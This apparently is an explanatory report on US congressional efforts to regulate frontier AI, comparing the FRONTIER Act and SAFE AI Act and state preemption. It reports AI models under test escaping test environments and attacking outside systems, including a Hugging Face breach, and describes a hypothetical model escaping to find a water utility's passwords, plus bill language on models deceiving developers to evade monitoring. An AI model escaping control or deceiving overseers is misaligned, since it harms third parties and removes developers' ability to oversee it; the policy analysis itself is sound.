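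The companies also brief Congress directly. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a House committee's staff a classified briefing on their latest models and the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly. Senior lawmakers can meet the executives themselves. Tolomia (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, within a week of the company's disclosure in July.

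A company can only pass on what it knows in these briefings. Anthropic briefed the committee's staff in April but did not learn until August that its model had attacked outside systems in January. Congress therefore has a greater need for people who can check what the companies tell it. Members outside the relevant committees are even worse off because they miss many of the briefings.

METR and Redwood Research are natural candidates, and their 91 pages on the Hugging Face breach are the best independent account of it. But they depended on OpenAI for their evidence. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini, although Casar's letter puts the start at 26 June. Either way, they could not examine the message board's beginnings in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the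 terms of the audit. METR was more positive, thanking OpenAI for about 1,300 agent transcripts and calling the arrangement "an excellent precedent".

Anthropic later offered METR better terms. Their agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers records from outside the incident period. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. METR still works with the company's permission, but its findings should give the caucus a firmer basis for questions than OpenAI's narrower review did.

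Former employees are another, more independent source. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and said publicly that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The plan covers "developments" as well as incidents, so the caucus could invite someone like Coxon to a briefing. A single researcher sees only part of a company, and people who resign in protest are hardly neutral, but they may know about problems that the company's spokesperson would leave out.

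### Whether the companies would shape their own rules

Some politicians think this kind of access is the problem. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, argues that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and set up political action committees to fund politicians. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, as Newsweek reported. He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had promised to campaign for strong state and federal AI rules.

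The objection applies to the caucus, although Massie was not writing about it, because developers come first on the caucus's list of people to invite. House rules stop companies from funding the caucus but do not stop their political action committees from donating to members' election campaigns.

OpenAI's lobbying gives Massie some support. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June Altman urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for government approval before a company releases a model, and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. On 9 September, OpenAI wrote to a number of congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. These positions are compatible, because a company can welcome binding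 rules and still oppose one that would let the government block its products. But the letter was awkwardly timed, coming a week after Casar had complained about how much OpenAI was holding back.

Control over information may matter more than lobbying, because it is harder to spot. If Anthropic had briefed the caucus on 30 July, it would have told members in good faith that the main fault lay in a badly configured test environment. Members would naturally have considered a rule on how to build test environments. The company's later findings point to the models themselves, which would call for a different and probably more demanding kind of rule. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but members who had already started drafting a bill might not have noticed the correction.

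The reply to Massie is that lawmakers need what developers know. Hugging Face could describe the attack but could not trace it to OpenAI. The organizations that Anthropic first contacted did not know that its models had been inside their systems. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's records to do their work. Without the companies' disclosures, lawmakers might well have missed that all of these attacks came from models under test, so a law that covered only the products companies sell would have prevented none of them.

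Massie's alternative is a president and cabinet secretaries willing to break the cycle, but moving the decisions to the executive branch would not obviously make them more independent. Those officials would also need the companies' information. In August the White House shared outlines of its voluntary AI security framework with a handful of technology companies, LaCasse reports, and as of 10 September it had not released the details to the public.

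The caucus can't avoid relying on developers, but it can choose who else to hear from. It could hear from the victim of an attack before the company responsible, put outside investigators on the same panel as the developer, and invite everyone back when the full reports come out. None of this requires legal powers or money, and it would help the caucus's credibility. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 74% of Americans said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

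## The two AI safety bills written by caucus members

Caucus members have written two broad bills on frontier AI. Either would legally require some of the disclosures that lawmakers could only request last summer.

The older bill is the FRONTIER Act, short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill grew out of a much longer draft from June, so it was not a rushed response to the breach. Still, the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Obernolte, Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam now belong to the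 caucus. The other two, Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, had not joined at its launch.

The newer bill is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, all caucus members, released an outline of it on 19 November, the day the caucus launched. Trahan's office released a revised FRONTIER Act the same day, so the caucus started with two different plans from its own members.

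### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill as introduced in July, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion arithmetic steps. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a company can't stay under the line by training a model in stages. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Its duties then depend on its size, measured together with its affiliates over the previous three years:

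| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a model card for each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | All of the above; publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
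| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of the above; accept continuing review by a licensed outside organization |

A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A start-up that had spent $20 billion on AI but hadn't yet sold anything would therefore stay in the lowest tier, which requires no framework, audit or registration.

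A second weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may eventually be as dangerous as the largest ones are now. Congress would have to change the law to cover such a model.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines quite narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

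- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in ways that are not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore excludes a model that repeats information from a chemistry textbook, even if a poisoner reads the answer. It probably also excludes an AI agent that commits a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each, because no single theft comes near $1 billion.

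### Model cards, risk frameworks and audits

Every frontier developer would have to publish a model card, a public report on a model, before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The July announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), uses the name "model card", while the bill calls it a transparency report. The card would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how far outsiders took part in those assessments. Companies could black out trade secrets and security details, but they would have to explain each omission and send the government the full version.

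Companies would have to publish a model card only when they make a model available to others, so OpenAI would not have had to publish one for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The larger developers would, however, have to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary about every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Large developers would also have to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It would have to set out:

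- the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous
- how it tests for those capabilities and decides whether to release a model or use it internally
- how it protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- how it responds to incidents
- who inside the company makes sure that all this happens

The Commerce Department would issue minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days. The company would have to comply with its own framework, so breaking a promise in it would become an offense. The company would still choose its own risk thresholds.

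The yearly outside audit for large developers checks whether a company has kept to its framework. If the framework promises to test once a year whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the company runs that test, it passes that part of the audit. Very large developers would face a second, harder check, in which a licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The verifier could conclude that one test a year is far too few. It would have to report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

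The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage would cause $100 million in damage on average, so on a simple reading it would pass if it were likely to bring benefits of $1 billion. The bill does not prescribe this calculation, and regulators might insist on a more cautious one. But a very profitable model could apparently be allowed to pose a larger risk of disaster than a less useful one, and the people harmed might not be those who benefit.

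Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their license if models they had approved turned out not to meet the standard. But they would also have some reasons to be lax, because each developer would hire its own verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection might be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, but it leaves the risk of losing their license as the main incentive to be careful.

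### Incident reports, penalties and emergency orders

Under the July bill, a frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The clock starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

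- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the second category requires actual harm, so the list already covers some events that cause none. The fourth does not apply to deception during an evaluation meant to provoke it, which seems sensible, because companies would otherwise have to file a report whenever such a test worked. However, the bill does not define loss of control, the category that most of last summer's incidents would have to fit.

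Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. That presumably includes a developer's employees, but the bill does not protect them from retaliation for reporting.

A developer that breaks the rules on reports, frameworks or audits would owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. These penalties are modest for the companies that would pay them. The US attorney general could sue to collect, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

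The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

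Policy Gradients, a think-tank newsletter favorable to the bill, called this power unique, though it is less unusual now. The bill would give the government clear legal authority to issue these orders. It would also make them the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Trahan's revisions of 19 November

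Trahan's revision makes five main changes, and each one addresses a weakness in the July text.

**Assured access for evaluators**

Under the July bill, verifiers could already request records, systems and staff, and see them without redactions. But developers could impose "reasonable" security rules on verifiers, and a dispute over what is reasonable could use up much of a six-month review. A company can also control much of an evaluation by setting its scope, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research.

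The government would assign evaluators, so the developer would no longer choose who checks it. An evaluator that depends on a company for repeat business has an incentive to go easy on it, and a rule against financial interests doesn't fully remove that incentive.

**Corrective orders.** In the July text, a verifier that found a weakness would recommend a fix, and the developer would have 14 days to report what it had done or planned to do in response. That section did not clearly require the developer to make the fix, although later regulations might have. The government's only clear remedy was an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophe. A corrective order lets the government act on a serious fault before a catastrophe is imminent.

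**An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.** The July bill created an under secretary with a long list of tasks, including writing several sets of regulations within 180 days, but gave the position no office or budget. The fees the bill allowed would pay only for running the register of developers.

Companies would have to tell the government about near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. This is probably the most useful change for learning about a problem early. It might have covered the warning that OpenAI missed in late May. The July bill would have required the company to report that warning only if it amounted to loss of control.

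Obernolte has not formally backed the changes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he is not on the revised bill and that Trahan is still in talks with him. That leaves unclear which of the changes, if any, he objects to. The July version had three Republican sponsors, but the revision can't be called bipartisan for now.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is probably the bill that Beyer and Jacobs floated at The Curve in the autumn, with Maloy instead of Moran as its Republican partner. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises that it will require frontier developers to:

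- adopt safety frameworks
- report incidents
- disclose more about their work
- accept strong government oversight, with due process for the companies
- pay civil penalties for violations

The government would also get "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

The announcement did not specify the numerical threshold for counting as a frontier developer, the deadline for reporting an incident, the fines for breaking the rules, or whether a near miss counts as an incident. The sponsors also described the supervision differently. Jacobs warned against relying on "a company's promise", while Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". The outside reviewer could be a private auditor or a federal official, and the choice would matter a great deal to both the companies and the budget. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the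 wording from experts and safety leaders, and working with the committees of jurisdiction.

By 4 December the sponsors had a discussion draft that answered some of these questions. Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. (The third, the MONITOR Act by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.) Under the SAFE draft, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

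Two other parts of the draft have no counterpart in the FRONTIER Act of July. The first would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In principle, an organization in Hugging Face's position could sue the developer without having to show that the developer had been careless, though much would depend on the exact wording. The second would let the federal AI standards office limit how fast a company's models improve or how much goes into developing them, and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

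The main weakness is the timetable. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. The FRONTIER Act's toughest review might not start any sooner. The act's frameworks and audits would start after a year, but a very large developer would have a year to hire a verifier from the day the government first licensed one with room for a new client. If the Commerce Department took its full 180 days to write the licensing rules, that review would also take about 18 months to begin.

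The two bills compare as follows. The entries for the FRONTIER Act describe the July text unless they mention November.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte, Trahan and four others; in November, Trahan without Obernolte | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Safety standards | Companies write their own frameworks, within minimum requirements from the government | The government sets standards that models must meet |
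| Who examines the models | Licensed private verifiers, which the government assigns in the November version | Federal evaluators inside the companies |
| When | At least every six months | Before internal use or release |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours; near misses added in November | Required |
| Fixing ordinary faults | Verifiers recommend changes; corrective orders added in November | The Secretary of Commerce can block release |
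| Emergency power | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce can halt a model |
| Money at stake | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Civil penalties, and liability for what models do to third parties |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | The federal standards office could impose them |

### One near miss under both bills

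Tarnbrook, a hypothetical company, has taken in $8 billion and spent $14 billion on AI over the past three years. On a Monday morning, a research model that Tarnbrook uses only internally gets out of its test environment and finds working passwords for a water utility's control system. An engineer notices 40 minutes later and shuts the model down before it logs in. Nobody is hurt, and the utility doesn't know what happened.

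Tarnbrook is a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, so all of its duties apply:

1. **Deciding whether the event counts.** Under the July text, the only category that fits is loss of control. Tarnbrook's lawyers could argue that the engineer stopped the model, so the company never lost control of it. In the November version, the event is a near miss, and the argument is much harder to make.
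2. **Reporting it.** If the event counts, Tarnbrook has until Thursday morning under the 72-hour rule. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use. If the model could still reach the control system and endanger people, Tarnbrook must also tell law enforcement by Tuesday.
3. **Government review.** The under secretary has to review the report and may order an extra assessment of the company.
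4. **The verifier's response.** Suppose the verifier decides that its last favorable assessment no longer holds. It has seven days to issue a new report. Tarnbrook then has seven days to reply, and the verifier another seven to judge the reply. The government should have Tarnbrook's answer and the verifier's opinion within four weeks of the verifier's decision.
5. **Making Tarnbrook fix the problem.** If Tarnbrook's answer is inadequate, the November version allows a corrective order. Under the July text, the government would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be difficult once the engineer had switched the model off.

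If Tarnbrook reported a month late, it would owe up to $30 million, or about 0.4% of its revenue over the three years. That penalty alone probably wouldn't determine whether it reported on time. A company might be more afraid of the publicity, or of an employee reporting the incident first.

Incident reports would go to the Commerce Department and to the state attorneys general who have asked for them, so the caucus would not see them automatically. Congress would get a yearly summary of incidents, starting by January 2028, with the companies' names removed. It would hear sooner only if the Secretary issued an emergency order, which four committees would receive within three days. One of them is House Energy and Commerce, so the caucus might hear about the worst cases from its members there.

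Under the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators would ideally have tested the research model before Tarnbrook's staff started using it, and might have found that it tended to escape. If the standards covered such behavior, the company would have had to correct it before staff used the model. If the model still escaped, Tarnbrook would have to report the incident, provided the final text covers near misses, and the presence of federal staff in the building would make the incident harder to conceal. The Secretary could halt the model if the danger were serious and immediate. The utility lost nothing, so it would have little to sue for, but if the model had shut off the water, the liability rule could cost Tarnbrook far more than a fine.

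The timing of the escape matters under both bills. If it happened in the first 18 months after the SAFE AI Act became law, the government might have little to use besides the emergency power. If it happened while Tarnbrook was still training the model, before any internal use, the federal tests might come too late. No reporting deadline helps if the company hasn't noticed the escape. Under the July bill's wording, Anthropic's 72 hours to report its model's January attack would have started only in August, when the company found out about it.

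### The advocates' test

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders with their minimum demands for a federal law. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Institute for Family Studies and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter (ARI, 2026). At the time, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The letter did not discuss either House bill, but its three demands are a useful test for both.

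Its first and most important demand was that the government, "not AI companies", set binding and enforceable safety standards. The SAFE AI Act meets this demand, at least in the December draft. The FRONTIER Act meets about half of it. The government would decide what a framework must cover and could penalize a company that ignored its own framework, but the company would still decide how much danger is acceptable. Trahan's revision didn't change this enough to satisfy Hashim and colleagues, who describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

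The letter also asked for mandatory, independent and transparent evaluations, and for more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. The FRONTIER Act's reviews are mandatory for the biggest companies, which would have to publish them with some redactions. Having the government assign the verifiers would make them more independent than in July. But verifiers report on a schedule, so a company could release a model between reviews. The SAFE AI Act requires testing before release. It is less clear whether it would be as transparent, since federal evaluators could keep their results confidential unless the law required them to publish.

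ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* gives a further reason to prefer the SAFE approach at the start. It argues that the government has to do the checking itself at first because no established market of independent private evaluators exists yet, and that it can hand over the work gradually if one develops. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act evidently knew about this problem, since they tied the start of the reviews to the first available verifier and asked for a yearly government study of the market. But if good verifiers were slow to appear, the reviews would start later. ARI's approach is also difficult, because the government would have to hire many people whom AI companies also want.

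Both bills now meet the third demand, for a federal floor, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced some state rules.

The SAFE AI Act comes close to meeting all three tests, and the revised FRONTIER Act meets one and much of another. The signatories called their demands a minimum and mentioned whistleblower protections and safety rules for children's chatbots as worthwhile additions.

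Opinion among supporters of regulation has shifted quickly. In July, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so much state law. After the sponsors narrowed that part, he called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a press release carried by Capitol Releases, though he added that it still had flaws. By December, Hashim and colleagues were ranking its stronger successor behind the SAFE AI Act. These judgments are consistent because the alternatives kept improving, but a bill that looked ambitious in July now looks cautious.

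### Industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

Some in the industry support at least one of these bills. When Trahan and Beyer wrote to House leaders in September, Trahan's office listed "industry stakeholders" and AI safety organizations among those who had endorsed the FRONTIER Act.

The clearest objection is Sam Altman's, that companies should not need government approval to release a model. Under the FRONTIER Act of July, developers would have to register, publish and report, but they could release a model without approval, and the government could stop them only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act would require approval, or something very close to it, because a model would have to meet federal standards and the Secretary could block its release. Jacobs' reply to this kind of objection is that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."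 Maloy replies that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before those systems go into wide use, and that in return they would get clear rules.

Anthropic's position was less clear until October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today, and could prevent stronger rules later. Safety advocates reacted angrily, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft is not a direct reply to the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic asks for strong rules in public and privately proposed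 weaker ones than two members of Congress had already introduced, so it is reasonable to infer that it finds their bill too demanding.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have answered worries about cost and growth mostly through the design of the bill. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte said the bill concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models, and gives them "clear rules of the road". A smaller company that trains a frontier model would have to provide only model cards and incident reports. The bill also lets companies protect trade secrets in what they publish, and exempts the verifiers' reports from public records requests. With these concessions, the public would see less of the evidence, and would have to trust the verifiers and the Commerce Department to use the evidence it can't see.

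The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act will probably be the hardest part to defend to the companies. A company can plan for fines because they have a limit, but damages for what an agent does on other people's networks might not have one. Supporters would answer that the rule would work for this reason, since it gives developers a reason to prevent harm that no regulator has thought of. The sponsors' November announcement didn't mention liability, so they have yet to make that case in detail.

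### The caucus has endorsed neither bill

The caucus backed neither bill at its launch, and there is no sign that it has done so since. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline didn't mention the caucus, although the bill's three sponsors were joining the caucus that day. Beyer is the only co-chair who has sponsored either bill.

The caucus prefers bipartisan bills, which currently favors the SAFE AI Act because Maloy, a Republican, supports it. The FRONTIER Act was bipartisan in July, but the revised version won't be unless Obernolte or another Republican signs on. The caucus could in theory endorse both bills, since House rules don't limit how many it supports. Its members would still have to decide whether they want federal employees or licensed private organizations to examine the models.

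## Where the members disagree

Caucus members disagree about whether a federal AI law should override the AI laws that states have already passed, and about how strictly Congress should regulate AI. Most of the members' proposals would require companies to test their models and report accidents, but Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat, wants to ban some models. The co-chairs named no bill when they launched the caucus, so they did not have to take a side on either question.

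### Preemption, freezes and floors

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. Congress can also go further and stop states from regulating a subject at all, or it can expressly leave them room. Lawyers call the displacement of state law preemption. For AI, Congress has three main options:

- Full preemption would permanently bar states from regulating the subject, even where federal law has no rule of its own.
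- A temporary freeze would do the same for a fixed number of years.
- A federal floor would set a national minimum and leave states free to be stricter.

How well any of these approaches protects the public depends on the federal rules that come with it. A strict federal law that fully preempts state law might do more for safety than a weak one that sets a minimum and lets states go further, since few states could examine a frontier model themselves.

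Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, counts two earlier failed attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws. The better known would have suspended state rules for ten years without putting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. State lawmakers then continued with their own bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described proposals that month in California, New York and Michigan, where a Republican sponsored the bill.

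### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states now have laws on frontier AI. According to KPMG (2026), Illinois modeled its law on the other two. Under all three, developers of the largest models must publish how they assess and control the risks, and must tell the state about serious incidents. The details differ:

- **California.** SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and fines go up to $1 million per violation.
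- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

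The federal bills borrow heavily from these laws. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has the same thresholds for injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act. California's definition also covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the FRONTIER Act has almost the same phrase. The members who would override the state laws therefore don't seem to object much to their content. They mostly disagree with other members about who should write and enforce the rules.

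The state laws may also burden the companies less than the dispute suggests. Brookings, a think tank, finds that much of California's law codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. From January, a developer operating in both states will have to report a serious incident to New York within three days, so it will gain little from California's longer deadline. Audits are harder to combine because two states could ask auditors to check different things.

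### The three-year freeze in the June draft

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Four colleagues joined them and later also sponsored the FRONTIER Act. The draft proposed that for three years no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026).

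The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including setting training goals, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people use a model after deployment and apply general laws, such as those against fraud. People could also still sue under a state's common law. A state could therefore punish a company whose chatbot harmed a child, but could not tell the company how to test the chatbot beforehand.

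The distinction would have mattered in July. OpenAI was still testing the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a state rule requiring the company to report the model's escape would probably have counted as regulating development. State prosecutors could have relied only on general laws, such as those against hacking.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected the freeze to reach the frontier safety laws of all three states, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law, on watermarks for AI-generated content. The office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws, but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

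In exchange, companies would have had new federal duties. Large developers would have faced outside audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have sued to enforce the audit rules. An employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation could have won reinstatement and double back pay. On paper, these terms are tougher than anything in the three state laws. A developer in breach for ten days could have owed $10 million, ten times New York's maximum for a first violation.

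The exchange was less even for the other laws on the list. The freeze covered every AI model, while the audits applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The nearest replacement for California's rule on training data appears to be a pilot program for a voluntary documentation template.

The federal audits and the freeze would have expired together, three years after the bill became law. That would have pushed Congress to revisit the subject, because if it did nothing, the companies would lose their protection from state rules and the public would lose the audits. But states could not have passed new laws on development in the meantime. When the freeze ended, they would have had to start again with the rules they wrote in 2025 and 2026, for models several generations more capable.

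### Why leading Democrats rejected it

The most damaging response came from Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who now sit in the caucus with Obernolte and Trahan. They lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, which announced on the day the draft was released that it could not support it. The commission said that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that it and many groups it had consulted believed the text could not serve as a basis for productive talks, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

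Those statements don't mention state laws, but other opponents did. The AFL-CIO (the largest US federation of labor unions), the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) all opposed preemption. ARI's president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the present floor of state laws into a ceiling. He argued that states had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. ARI had already been running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's state.

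Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, was more sympathetic. He praised the draft's bipartisan approach and its serious treatment of loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". This is a more useful test than opposition to preemption in general. The June draft might have passed it on frontier safety, at least while the audits lasted, but it failed on training data.

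Lieu took a softer line five days after the release. He said that the commission spoke only for itself, agreed with Trahan that the matter was urgent, and added that a bill needs broad consensus. The draft didn't have that consensus. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Republican leaders didn't adopt it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill.

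Lieu also promised that the commission would propose its own framework to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, by the end of 2026, so the caucus may soon have a third broad plan from its own members.

### Obernolte's case for one national rule

Obernolte's position, as stated in the June draft's opening findings, is that AI development requires "uniform Federal oversight" because it matters to the whole national economy and to competition with other countries. In his statement on the release, he said a clear federal framework would promote innovation and keep the United States in the lead while protecting Americans from new risks. Trahan's office added that the federal government was better placed to run the transparency, audit and whistleblower rules.

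Supporters of preemption usually warn of a patchwork of state laws. In his order against state AI laws, President Trump argued that 50 sets of rules would stifle innovation and make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

The point about start-ups is weak when applied to frontier safety laws. New York's law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and Obernolte's own draft used the same threshold for its heaviest duties. State laws also don't form much of a patchwork so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of consensus around published safety frameworks in the three laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. KPMG thinks the state requirements could become a national standard in practice if Congress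 does nothing.

But convergence among the states also supports Obernolte's case for a national rule. A company trains a frontier model once and offers it nationwide, so it has to follow the strictest state's training rules wherever its customers live. Voters in Texas or Nebraska have no say over what legislators in Albany decide. Federal officials can also judge a model using classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, which state officials usually cannot use. These seem better reasons for a national rule than the burden on small companies.

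Carson's side answers that Congress might pass one law and then neglect it while the technology changes. The right choice depends largely on how likely that is. Someone who trusts Congress to update the rules every few years has little reason to want laws from 50 states as a backup. Congress has passed no broad AI safety law so far, which favors keeping the states involved.

### From a freeze to a floor

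The FRONTIER Act of July replaced the freeze with a uniform national standard for frontier developers. It would still have displaced some state rules, though fewer than the June draft. It also left out the draft's whistleblower protections, so whistleblowers would have had to rely on whatever survived of state laws such as California's.

By 19 November both of the members' proposals had moved to a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. Trahan had moved from a three-year freeze to a floor in less than six months. Sara Jacobs, the California Democrat behind the SAFE AI Act, called her bill "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican partner, Celeste Maloy, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

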